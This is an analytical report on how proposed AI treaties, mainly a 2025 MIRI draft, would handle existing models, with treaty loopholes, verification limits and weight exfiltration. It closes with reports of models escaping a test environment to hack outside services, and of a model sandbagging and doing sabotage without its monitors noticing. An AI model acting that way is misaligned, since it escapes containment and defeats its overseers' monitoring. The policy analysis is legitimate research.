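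The rule is oddly strict for small old models. A university might want to add 3 × 10^23 FLOP of training to a model that took 2 × 10^23. It could not do this in a single run, because the addition is above the post-training limit, even though the total would be half of what the draft allows for a new model. But it could apply to train a new model from scratch with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, which would cost more and might well produce a more capable model. Scher and colleagues were probably thinking of larger models, since they say in their notes that many existing models are above 10^24 FLOP.

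The draft also leaves unclear what happens to a model that is partly trained when the agreement takes effect. Suppose a company has used 6 × 10^23 of a planned 9 × 10^23 FLOP. If the unfinished model counts as an AI created before that day, the remaining 3 × 10^23 FLOP would be illegal post-training. If it doesn't, the whole run is below 10^24 FLOP and could continue with approval, although the company would have missed the requirement to report it before starting.

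### Why the authors leave old models in use

The main reason is that developers had already published the weights of many models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and Scher and colleagues conclude that it is "not feasible to prevent people from using them". They think it is feasible to prevent large modifications, presumably because a long training run needs many chips, which inspectors can monitor.

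This is a good argument for leaving DeepSeek-V3 alone, since there are copies of it all over the world. The argument is weak for closed models like GPT-4 and Grok-3, because a government could order OpenAI or xAI to withdraw them, and anyone could check that they were no longer on sale.

The MIRI draft also aims to preserve access to AI that it treats as safe, which benefits closed models. It describes its permissive design as an attempt to balance effectiveness against political viability. It would be much harder to win support for a treaty that shut down ChatGPT than for one that froze it roughly as it was.

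Both reasons depend on existing models being fairly harmless, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They write that once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control inference as well as training, and would need more invasive measures. The draft has no test for when that has happened, so governments would have to agree on one later, perhaps in a hurry.

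### DeepSeek-V3 and the post-training limit

Three examples show how the limits would apply to V3. The times assume sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, and use Scher and colleagues' figure of 7.3 days for 10^22 FLOP, which assumes 8-bit arithmetic and chips working at half their rated speed. The third column is the amount of text the company could train on. V3 uses only about 37 billion of its weights for each token, so by the usual rule of six operations per weight, training takes about 2.2 × 10^11 FLOP per token.

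| Further training of V3 | Time on 16 H100s | Text covered | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^21 FLOP | 3.7 days | 23 billion tokens | No report or approval |
| 5 × 10^22 FLOP | 37 days | 225 billion tokens | Report, and approval from both inspectors |
| 2 × 10^23 FLOP | 146 days | 900 billion tokens | Forbidden |

The first case covers nearly all ordinary fine-tuning. A law firm that wanted V3 to imitate its house style would need a few million tokens at most, and even a large medical publisher would struggle to reach 23 billion. The second case covers large projects, which a company would have to carry out in a monitored facility with foreign inspectors present.

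The draft's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP is about 3% of V3's original training compute. The post-training that produced R1 took about ten times the limit, by the estimates given earlier. Under the EU's one-third test, an outside company modifying V3 could also use about ten times the limit before the European Commission regarded it as the provider of a new model.

A fixed FLOP limit allows fewer training tokens for models that use more weights per token. Llama 3.1-405B uses all its weights for every token, so 10^23 FLOP would cover about 41 billion tokens, compared with 450 billion for V3. The limit is therefore stricter for Llama 3.1-405B, even though V3 is arguably more capable and so the model a safety treaty should restrict more.

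### The limit is within reach of unmonitored chips

Scher and colleagues chose sixteen H100s as the largest unmonitored cluster partly because it would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which they consider somewhat impractical. The same cluster would reach the post-training limit in 73 days, which is not long for a company or a determined hobbyist who can afford the chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the chips cost about $500,000 in mid-2025.

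In practice, it would be harder than this for the largest models. Sixteen H100s have enough memory to run V3, but training all its weights the usual way takes several times as much, because the software stores extra numbers for each weight. The owner could use a method that needs less memory, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals unchanged. The 73-day figure is more realistic for a model with, say, 30 billion weights.

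The next table extends the MIRI draft's figures to 10^23 FLOP. The last column gives the draft's suggested timetable for finding and registering clusters of each size after the agreement takes effect.

| H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days | Day 10 |
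| 100 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| Just over 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

The timetable conflicts with Article V, which gives governments 120 days to find and consolidate all clusters above sixteen H100s. If the smaller clusters took two years to find, the owner of 64 unregistered H100s could finish an illegal 10^23 run on an open-weight model in 18 days and have time for many more. The timetable works much better for new models, since 64 H100s would need six months to reach 10^24.

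### One long run or many short ones

The ban applies to "any post-training run exceeding" 10^23 FLOP, and the draft has no rule for adding up the compute of separate runs. A company that wanted to give V3 2 × 10^23 FLOP of further training could therefore try to split it into several runs, each starting from the weights the previous one produced.

If the company split the training into three runs of about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, each would be below the ban but would need approval. The inspectors would see the same model submitted three times and could refuse. If the company instead used twenty-one runs of 9.5 × 10^21 FLOP, each would be below 10^22 FLOP, so it would not have to tell anyone. On sixteen H100s, each of these smaller runs would take about a week and all twenty-one would take about five months, no longer than the single illegal run.

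A court or council would probably not accept splitting runs this way, because it would defeat the treaty's purpose. Article II also defines a training run as "any computational process" that optimises a model's parameters, which could include a planned series of runs. Other articles address similar forms of evasion. Article V forbids splitting up chips to stay below the cluster limit, and Article VIII restricts research into training methods designed to evade the compute thresholds. It would be easy to add a sentence about splitting runs.

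However, a cumulative limit would be harder to apply to open-weight models. Thousands of people publish fine-tuned versions of these models, often building on each other's versions. A student who downloaded the fifth version in such a chain would have no reliable way to find out how much training the first four had added. A workable rule might count only the training a company or group did itself and any earlier training it knew about.

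The draft is also unclear about which compute counts toward the limit in reinforcement learning. The model generates many attempts, which often takes more compute than updating the weights. If generating the attempts is part of the run, as the definition suggests, the developer reaches the limit sooner. If the developer generates them in advance as ordinary inference and trains on the best ones later, the compute used to generate them may not count.

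### Training a new model on an old one's answers

A developer could also leave V3 unchanged and train a small new model on its answers. The new model would start from random weights, so its training would count as pre-training, which has a limit of 10^24 FLOP. That is ten times the compute allowed for a single run of further training on V3. V3's own training would not count towards the new model's total, though it would under the recursive method in *Keep the Future Human*.

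The inspectors would have some control over training on V3's writing. For a run above 10^22 FLOP, they could see the training data, much of which would obviously be V3's, and the technical body could leave this technique off the whitelist. Nobody would check runs below 10^22 FLOP, which is enough compute to train a model with a billion weights on more than 1.6 trillion tokens.

If the small model already exists, training it on V3's answers is post-training, but this can take so little compute that the limit hardly restricts it. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained several existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written with R1's help, and the models became much better at mathematics. For a model with 32 billion weights, even allowing a generous 10,000 tokens per example and two passes through the data, this would take about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, about a third of what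 the draft lets anyone use without permission.

This weakens the draft's argument that governments can prevent large modifications. They could prevent modifications that use a lot of compute, but those that use little can still greatly change what a model can do. The limit would stop companies from repeating the most compute-intensive post-training of 2025 all at once, but not from copying much of its result into smaller models.

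### Running a model depends on the chips

The draft does not list the models people may run. Article V requires governments to put every cluster above sixteen H100-equivalents in a facility they have declared to the technical body, and Article VII requires continuous checks of the chips there. The notes mention "running old models" as a permitted activity, and also mention existing versions of ChatGPT.

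The draft would affect small users little. V3 fits on nine H100s, so a university could run it without declaring anything. A hospital with one server of eight H100s could run a compressed copy of Llama without declaring it either, and could add a second server. A third server in the same building would bring the total to 24 chips, which the draft gives as an example of a cluster that governments must monitor.

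Scher and colleagues would have clusters smaller than 1,000 H100s physically moved to secure facilities. A hospital, for example, would still own its chips and use them over a network. They don't consider this very onerous, since many companies already rent computers in the cloud. It might be more onerous for a hospital that bought its own servers to keep patients' records in the building.

Article VII sets the stricter condition. If the technical body decides that its methods can't provide enough assurance that the hardware is not doing prohibited work, the owner must switch the hardware off, and inspectors must keep checking that it stays off. This applies even if the owner is not at fault, so a company whose only data centre was difficult to inspect would have to stop serving a legal model, at least until it could move the weights elsewhere. In their notes, Scher and colleagues expect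 that with current technology the choice will probably be between constant on-site monitoring and switching the chips off.

The 2025 MIRI draft is meant to avoid disrupting most services. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100s could usually stay where they are, with monitoring equipment added, and customers might not notice the change. AI companies could install the equipment before the agreement took effect.

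The technical body could also restrict how the chips work. For example, it could have servers connected with slow cables, which would hinder large training runs much more than inference. It could limit the chips' speed too, but only to make it easier to tell permitted inference from forbidden work. It has no general power to ration the use of old models.

### Better prompts and banned research

The draft also allows people to improve an old model's results without training it. Article II's definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes anything that leaves the weights unchanged, "such as prompting". A company could therefore write better instructions for V3, run it for longer on each question or give it a web browser, and the draft sets no limit on how much its results could improve.

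Developing and publishing new techniques of this kind is less clearly allowed. Article VIII restricts research into better methods "for training general-purpose AI systems", which does not naturally include a new way of wording questions. But according to the article's notes, the ban has to cover better algorithms for inference as well as training. A government could rely on either text, though the article would normally prevail over the notes.

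Article VIII restricts how people can use existing models. If a company used Llama to help design a more efficient AI chip, the work would be restricted research, just as it would be if engineers did it without AI. The technical body could allow the work under supervision or ban it. Llama itself would remain legal, and the company could still use it to write advertisements, for example.

### Exceptions for safe uses

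Under Article IV, the technical body can allow supervised training runs above 10^24 FLOP for safe uses. It can also decide to approve such runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP unless there is a reason not to.

The article does not mention the 10^23 limit here. A medical company that wanted to train Llama further on patients' scans with 5 × 10^23 FLOP could argue that the run qualifies for easier approval because it falls between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. A strict inspector could reply that the exceptions cover only the other two thresholds. The company would probably win, because the power to make exceptions for safe "activities" is broad and it would be strange to allow a much larger run from scratch but not this one.

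If a company went ahead with development above the limits without permission, governments would at first assume, under Article II, that it was trying to create superintelligence. They would assume this even of a firm that had trained a customer-service chatbot past the limits. Article XII allows governments to respond to credible evidence of such an aim with sanctions, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military strikes on the hardware. The response must be necessary and proportionate, which should protect a firm like the chatbot maker.

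### Testing, amending and leaving

Under Article XIII, the technical body can test only models produced by declared training or post-training after the agreement took effect. If a company gave V3 5 × 10^22 FLOP of further training, the body could demand to test the result, but not the original. This hardly matters for V3, which anyone can download, but xAI could refuse to provide Grok-3 if nobody had trained it further.

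This omission is strange because the notes to Article XIII mention that a new prompting method could make an old AI perform much better on some critical test. The body would need access to old models to find this out. Even if it had access, the article would let it use the results only to reconsider the thresholds, the monitoring rules and the limits on research, not to withdraw a model. Lowering the thresholds would restrict only later training, whereas under Miotti's treaty it would also affect finished models.

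The draft also doesn't specify what happens to a model trained illegally. A government that discovers a forbidden run must report it, and stop it if it is still going. If the run has finished, no article requires anyone to delete the weights. The Executive Council could impose extra restrictions on the country's AI activities or take away hardware, but a copy already on the internet would be as hard to recall as V3.

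The parties would need to amend the treaty under Article XIV to ban the use of some existing models. This would be easier than amending most treaties, since an amendment takes effect as soon as the Executive Council unanimously agrees to it. While the United States and China were the council's only members, they could introduce such a ban for everyone. They could also leave it out indefinitely if their own companies depended on the models.

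Article XV contains the only rule clearly meant to stop anyone from deploying models above the thresholds. A state that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and help the others make sure it will be unable to train or deploy "systems above the Agreement thresholds". It would have to hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable, but it could keep its model weights. V3 was trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the state could still run it on nine H100s, a cluster too small for this rule to cover. The other parties could make sure that the state had no large AI services, but they could not honestly certify that it was unable to run V3.

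A country that never joined would be in a similar position. Members would normally refuse to sell it AI chips, but people there could still download open-weight models. Scher and colleagues mention that members could also cut off non-members' access to models over the internet, which would make using existing closed models a benefit of membership.

### More old models with every year of negotiation

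Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt the whole agreement at once. An appendix describes six stages, which they present as one possible path rather than a recommendation. Governments would negotiate the training ban in the third stage, and it would take effect in the fourth. Companies could keep training larger models until then.

All these models would count as existing ones on the day the agreement took effect. The draft has no earlier cut-off date, so a company that finished a run of 10^27 FLOP the evening before could keep the model and sell access to it. The company could also train the model further, using up to 10^23 FLOP per run, as with any other existing model. Governments that wanted to avoid a last-minute race would have to add a cut-off date in the past, as the negotiators of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did.

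Some of the early stages deal with existing models more directly than the final agreement does. In the first, the United States and China would promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. The promise would cover models of any age. In the second, they would exchange confidential annual reports on the purpose and abilities of their most important AI systems, without disclosing the weights. They would also notify each other of major deployments as well as training runs. Other countries could voluntarily report how many large models they had.

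By the fourth stage, governments could therefore have a fairly good list of the most capable closed models. But the final agreement requires a register only of chip clusters, not of models. Continuing the yearly reports would be an easy way to find out whether old models were becoming more dangerous.

### Ships were scrapped, but models would not be

Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty and the 1991 START treaty to show that a treaty can set a limit below what countries already have. The naval powers had to cut their battleship fleets, and the United States and the Soviet Union each had to phase out more than four thousand nuclear warheads.

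Both treaties are good precedents for a low limit but poor ones for the draft's treatment of old models. They limited what countries could have, so countries had to get rid of anything above the limit. The MIRI draft limits what people can do after it takes effect and leaves every existing model in place, including those far above 10^24 FLOP.

The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Scher and colleagues also cite, is a much closer parallel to the MIRI draft. It banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons but did not require either side to dismantle larger bombs it had already tested. Scher and colleagues describe the treaty's purpose as hindering the development of bigger warheads, and their draft has a similar purpose.

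The 2025 MIRI draft applies the approach of the naval treaties and START to chips instead of models. Governments would have to count their large clusters, declare where they are, give notice before moving chips and obtain a certificate when they destroy any. This makes sense because chips, like battleships, are physical objects. Only a few companies can build chips, and nobody can copy them the way they could copy a model file.

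### The book's version and the 2026 summary

An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. This version has the same limits of 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, and gives the same reason for letting people use old models. The main differences are in who decides and how much research is allowed.

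| | Book version, September 2025 | Agreement, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | A new international agency, with a council of 15 states | A coalition led by the United States and China |
| Post-training between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP | Report; silence for 30 days counts as approval | Written approval from US and Chinese inspectors |
| Permitted techniques | No whitelist | Only those on a whitelist |
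| Exceptions for safe uses | Two-thirds vote of the council | Technical body, subject to a veto |

The book version is easier for the company that wants to train V3 with another 5 × 10^22 FLOP. The company would report the run and could start after a month if the agency hadn't replied, though the agency could extend the waiting period as often as it liked. Under the November version, a single Chinese or American inspector could stop the project.

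The book version is stricter about research. It restricts improvements to the methods for creating frontier models if they would make AI more capable, or more efficient to develop, deploy or use. A better way of compressing V3 to run on cheaper machines could be restricted, because compression changes the weights. It would probably be legal under the November version, which restricts only training methods that bring general AI significantly closer to superintelligence or greatly reduce the compute needed to develop it. A new prompting technique would be legal under the book version too, since If Anyone Builds It uses the definition that excludes prompting.

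The book mentions eight H100s as a clearly safe limit for unmonitored clusters, half the number in both drafts. The November notes also discuss lowering the limit to eight. That would double the time an unmonitored cluster needs to reach 10^23 FLOP, to about five months. Nobody could then run the full version of V3, which needs nine H100s, on an unmonitored cluster, although a more compressed copy would still fit.

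Shorter accounts of the agreement leave out most of this. When Scher and colleagues announced it, they described limits on training "new AIs" and gave the thresholds of 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but did not mention the ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP. A reader could easily conclude that companies could keep training their old models. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, includes the ban but does not explain that it was written for older models, or that people could still run them. MIRI also describes the power-off rule as a duty to shut down the whole facility if inspectors can't verify its chips, but Article VII only requires the owner to switch off the AI hardware. A data centre that also hosted ordinary websites could keep those running.

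## Could a ban on holding or running existing models be verified?

Inspectors could probably confirm that no large company was selling access to a banned model, but with current methods they could not rule out that someone had kept a copy or was running one on a few chips. This is a serious problem for a ban on possession like Miotti's, and one reason the MIRI draft restricts training instead. In their notes to that draft, Scher and colleagues write that it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new AI than to check that an existing one is not doing dangerous work.

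### What an inspector has to find

A large training run needs thousands of chips working for weeks or months. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) compares the power consumption of one H100 chip to that of an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them uses about as much electricity as a town. The trained model, however, is a file that can be stored on a device small enough to fit on a desk.

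Koopmanschap and Barten examined how small a data centre must be to escape outside notice. One with 10,000 H100s needs a large cooling plant, which looks odd on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. They cite a test in which software for detecting data centres in satellite images found every facility in the sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

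The table compares training DeepSeek-V3 from scratch with running it. The training times use the MIRI draft's assumptions about chip speed, and the last column assumes each copy runs on nine H100s. The bottom row extends Koopmanschap and Barten's figures to the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored.

| H100s | Power | Visible from outside | Time to train V3 | Copies of V3 it can run |
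|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling plant | 3.5 days | 1,100 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like a hospital's | 5 weeks | 110 |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air conditioning | 1 year | 11 |
| 16 | 16 kW | Nothing distinctive | 6 years | 1 |

Sixteen chips are enough to run a model like V3, though nearly useless for training one. Inspectors looking for illegal use therefore have to consider very small clusters, which those looking for illegal training can ignore, at least for now.

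Some chips are also missing from public records. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If those were all H100s, they could run about 110,000 copies of V3. Intelligence agencies may know more than the public, but they would have to find nearly all of these chips to rule out secret use.

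### DeepSeek-V3 on sixteen chips

V3's 671 billion weights take up 671 gigabytes when stored at one byte each. Sixteen H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold 1,280 gigabytes, so the model fits, with 609 gigabytes left for the temporary data it uses while answering.

This cluster could serve hundreds of people at once. Generating a token takes roughly 7.4 × 10^10 operations, two for each of the 37 billion weights V3 uses per token. Even at a tenth of their rated speed, sixteen H100s could generate about 21,000 tokens a second, enough for 400 people each receiving 50 tokens a second. A government department could give its whole staff access on a cluster too small to require monitoring under the MIRI draft.

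Lowering the limit to eight chips would exclude only the full version of V3. A version compressed to half a byte per weight takes up about 336 gigabytes and fits on five H100s. A treaty would have to monitor every cluster of more than four chips to exclude the compressed version too, and people could then compress the model further or run it slowly on other hardware.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider whether controls on chips could stop people running a particular model. They think this might be feasible, though very difficult, if the model needed more than 64 of the best chips. V3 needs far fewer than that. If the model could run on consumer hardware, they think stopping people from running it would probably be infeasible.

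### Why deletion proves little

A ban on holding a model requires that no copies remain. Inspectors who watch a company wipe the disks that hold the model can confirm that those copies are gone, but not that there are no others. Nuclear inspectors can detect missing uranium by comparing the amount that enters a plant with the amount that leaves. Copying a file leaves the original intact, so making a copy creates no shortage for inspectors to detect.

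In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who also worked on the MIRI draft, calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Barnett points out that ordinary training produces many copies, because developers spread instances of the model across chips and regularly save checkpoints, which are versions of the weights from partway through training. Even if developers kept tamper-proof logs of all this, someone might recover the weights from physical traces of the computation, such as changes in power use (a side channel). The developer has the easiest access to the hardware and may be the one trying to keep a copy.

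Barnett is writing about models that could cause a catastrophe, but the argument applies to any model. It is stronger for existing models, because nobody was keeping logs for a treaty when developers trained them. A company or government that had deleted every copy could not prove this to a suspicious rival, which might then keep its own copy as a precaution.

### Models that only one company holds

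Verification is most likely to work for a closed model that has never left its developer's computers. Scher and Thiergart suggest confining such a model's weights to the data centre where the developer trained it, or to a few others, so that monitors would know everywhere the model could run. In 2024 they estimated that developing this approach would take one to five years. The security would have to work against the country that operates the data centre as well as against outside thieves.

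Confinement can only provide assurance that a model has not been copied since confinement began. If an employee copied a model in 2025 and inspectors sealed the data centre in 2030, the seal would not reveal the earlier copy.

Weights can also leak through the model's answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who controls the server and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking responses. At one hidden bit per token, leaking a model the size of V3 would take about 5.4 trillion tokens, or 54 days for a service producing 100 billion tokens a day.

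To catch this, a verifier must know which answers the model could legitimately have produced. This is hard because a model can answer the same question differently each time, partly because the software chooses words at random and partly because of small rounding differences between chips. Rinberg and colleagues worked out which differences are legitimate and developed two ways of estimating them. They tested their method on several open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion weights and report that it can provide strong protection at little extra cost. The results are encouraging, but V3 is more than twenty times larger than the largest of these models, so they do not show that the method would work for a frontier service. Research on the problem continues, for example in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026).

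### Models shared with cloud hosts

Some closed models are also on other companies' computers. Microsoft, for example, has sold access to GPT-4 through its cloud service. Inspectors would be able to list the hosts from contracts and payment records, but each host may have backups in several countries and many employees with access to those backups.

Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop weights from spreading beyond a limited group, but would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody in the group had made further copies. Weights can leak quickly from such a group. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and about a week later somebody posted them online for anyone to download.

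A developer could encrypt the weights so that only certain chips could read them. Scher and Thiergart mention this option but warn that the chips may not be secure enough. Encryption would also do nothing about unencrypted copies that hosts already have.

### Open-weight models

Nobody has a complete list of who holds copies of V3 or Llama 3.1-405B. A website may record how many times people have downloaded a model from it, but not how many copies they made afterwards or which ones they have deleted. To verify a ban on possession, inspectors would have to search private drives all over the world, and a person could still hide an encrypted copy.

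Checking who runs an open-weight model is slightly easier than checking who holds a copy, because running it requires chips. But Barnett thinks it could become effectively impossible to stop people from using a released model if it can run on a cluster too small to monitor. He also thinks a dangerous future model would very likely be small enough to run on such a cluster.

### Two ways to monitor running models

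Barnett names two ways to monitor inference. Monitors could look for forbidden workloads, such as work on biological weapons or AI research, or they could check that chips run only approved models.

Looking for forbidden workloads would suit a treaty that let people keep using old models for harmless purposes. One method is a classifier, a smaller program that reads users' questions and the model's answers and flags suspicious ones. Scher and Thiergart estimate that classifiers would take one to two years to develop, but warn that it may be hard to verify that an uncooperative operator is using them. Looking for forbidden workloads would not enforce a complete ban on V3, because a letter a hospital wrote with V3 would look as harmless as one written with a permitted model.

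A list of approved models fits a complete ban better. An operator would declare which model had produced its answers, and a data centre trusted by all sides would rerun a sample to check whether that model could have produced them. Without the work of Rinberg and colleagues, an operator who secretly switched models could also blame the differences here on rounding.

Both approaches require monitors to know where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart say that controlling how people use a model requires monitors to know about every running copy, and each copy to have the intended oversight. A hidden cluster fails the first requirement, however good the classifier is. Barnett therefore concludes that if a catastrophically dangerous model existed, governments would have to consolidate and monitor even the small clusters that could run it. He thinks this might be prohibitively difficult and that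 it would be far easier not to train such a model.

The MIRI draft would let its technical body limit the speed of the cables between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart consider such limits especially promising for policing training, but they would not help with a ban on existing models, because the owner could go on running a banned model as before.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, from security features inside chips to whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. These layers cover both training and deployment, but mainly for work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Baker and colleagues think only two layers, the on-chip security features and the devices that intercept data passing between chips, might work for small-scale use of a frontier model. Many of the necessary technologies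 do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested against attempts to break them.

The other layers have trouble detecting violations that involve few chips or few people. Suppose inspectors use power meters to check that a data centre with 10,000 H100s is doing only its declared work, and the measurements are accurate to within 1%. Undeclared work on 100 chips could go unnoticed, and that is enough to run eleven copies of V3. Whistleblowers are also less likely to come forward if only a few trusted people know about the secret copy.

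Barnett says chip-monitoring tools need to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations before they can withstand attacks by states. The research so far supports developing inference monitoring further, but it does not show that governments could use it to enforce a worldwide ban.

### What the eight proposals would check

Koopmanschap and Barten categorized the measures in eight proposals. Four are the proposals that set compute limits, and the other four focus on verification: the papers by Baker and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart, a 2024 paper by Wasil and colleagues, and a 2025 report by Harack and colleagues.

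None of the categories specifically covers deleting weights, finding copies or monitoring inference. The table lists those that come closest. The last column lists ways governments could apply them to existing models, but these are inferred.

| Measure | Proposals that include it | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspectors | All except *Keep the Future Human* | Checking what declared chips are running |
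| Rerunning declared work | MIRI draft; Baker and colleagues; Scher and Thiergart | Checking which model produced an answer |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Al Ramiah and colleagues; *A Narrow Path* | Finding out who rents enough chips to run a large model |
| Licences for developers or users | *A Narrow Path*; *Keep the Future Human* | Requiring permission to run a model |
| Whistleblower protections | MIRI draft; Wasil and colleagues; Harack and colleagues; Baker and colleagues; Scher and Thiergart | Learning about secret copies |

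The survey's categories are too broad to show some relevant measures. Scher and Thiergart's paper includes confinement of weights and inference classifiers, neither of which has its own row in the survey. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose model locking, which also controls weights, and Aguirre proposes metered inference, which controls the running of models. So at least three of the eight proposals have measures aimed at weights or inference, but none of these measures would find a copy of V3 that someone had already downloaded.

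### What a ban could do without full verification

Governments ban many things they cannot fully detect. A ban on existing models could still be useful because it could end commercial hosting, remove public downloads and stop governments from using the models openly. The evidence is strongest for commercial hosting.

A company that serves a model to millions of people needs customers, advertising and thousands of chips, so it can hardly operate in secret. The withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows that a government can take a commercial model out of use, at least for several weeks. But those models were closed and Anthropic was obeying its own government, so the case does not show that a treaty could stop hosts in many countries from offering V3.

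Baker and colleagues note that checking public services would miss large private uses, such as disinformation campaigns, cyberattacks or unsafe research. A dishonest operator might also recognise the inspectors' questions and answer them with a permitted model.

A ban is less likely to eliminate downloads. Governments could make the main websites remove a model, and inspectors could easily check that they had. After the LLaMA leak, Meta asked websites to take down copies and links, but people could still find the weights elsewhere. Removal would probably reduce casual use, which may be worthwhile, but would do little to stop someone determined to get the file.

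The evidence on open use by states comes from weapons treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system. No government openly claims to have biological weapons today, but the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme for years after joining. A similar ban on AI models might stop a ministry from announcing that it used V3, but not from using it on an isolated network. The comparison makes a ban look rather more effective than it would be, because AI models have many more legitimate uses than biological weapons and governments would be giving up more.

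Negotiators have sometimes left out of a treaty what they could not check. Scher and colleagues point to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which did not cover underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect. An AI treaty could similarly ban large commercial services but not private copies, so that the ban covered only what inspectors could confirm.

Whether such a partial ban would be enough depends on how many copies of the model people would need to do harm. If they needed thousands working together, closing large services and monitoring large data centres would remove much of the danger. If they needed only one copy on nine chips, a partial ban could take the model away from law-abiding hospitals while leaving it with a state willing to cheat. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a frontier model might be dangerous even in small-scale use.

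## Does the case for leaving existing models in use still hold in 2026?

The case still looks reasonable for most models from before 2026, but it is much weaker for the newest ones. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI says can find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. If the MIRI draft took effect today, Astra would count as an existing model, so OpenAI could keep it, run it in monitored data centres and even publish its weights.

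The argument for exempting existing models rests on three claims:

- Running an existing model cannot cause a catastrophe.
- Running existing models does not greatly speed up the creation of more dangerous ones.
- Nobody can make an existing model much more capable without a large training run, which inspectors could detect.

A model that is harmless in itself could still make a training ban ineffective if it helped people design a dangerous successor that needed little compute. Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it can cause large-scale harm directly, if it can substantially help to develop another model that can, or if someone could modify it to do either. He would let people keep running existing models because he believes none is dangerous in this sense, but he doesn't test the claim on particular models.

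In 2025, MIRI made a cautious version of the claim about research speed, referring to the models available that August. It also accepted that more dangerous models would require controls on inference, so the case for the exemption was always open to revision.

### Can running an existing model cause a catastrophe?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets capability levels at which the company must add safeguards. The April 2025 version covers severe harm, defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI may not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

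Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

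Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because some of these flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Astra succeeded far more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by experts, it built an attack that could run commands on the computer itself after a browser opened a file. It also found a way to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

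This is far from a demonstrated catastrophe. OpenAI ran the tests itself, and it has a commercial reason to advertise a powerful model. An attacker would also need to choose a target where a break-in could do enormous damage, and defenders can use the same model to find flaws first. But the designation also hurt OpenAI by delaying parts of Astra's development and release. The evidence is at least strong enough that a treaty should no longer assume existing models are harmless.

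OpenAI believes its safeguards reduce the risk enough for release. In tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate programs monitor for misuse that gets past the refusals, but they run on OpenAI's servers. Anyone who stole Astra's weights could run the model without that monitoring, and could probably remove most of the refusals with a little post-training. Astra may therefore be safe enough as a service but much too dangerous if its weights are stolen. The MIRI draft exempts both the service and the weights, and it doesn't require OpenAI to keep any of its safeguards in place.

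Models can also cause harm without being misused. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). This happened during a cybersecurity test, so a ban on training would not have prevented it. Astra was not involved. OpenAI later built a simulation based on the incident, in which models without production safeguards could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

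That is encouraging, but other results make it harder to rely on. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers instructed Astra to do badly in tests, it could do so without its monitors noticing. It could also sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. The test conditions were artificial, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules overall.

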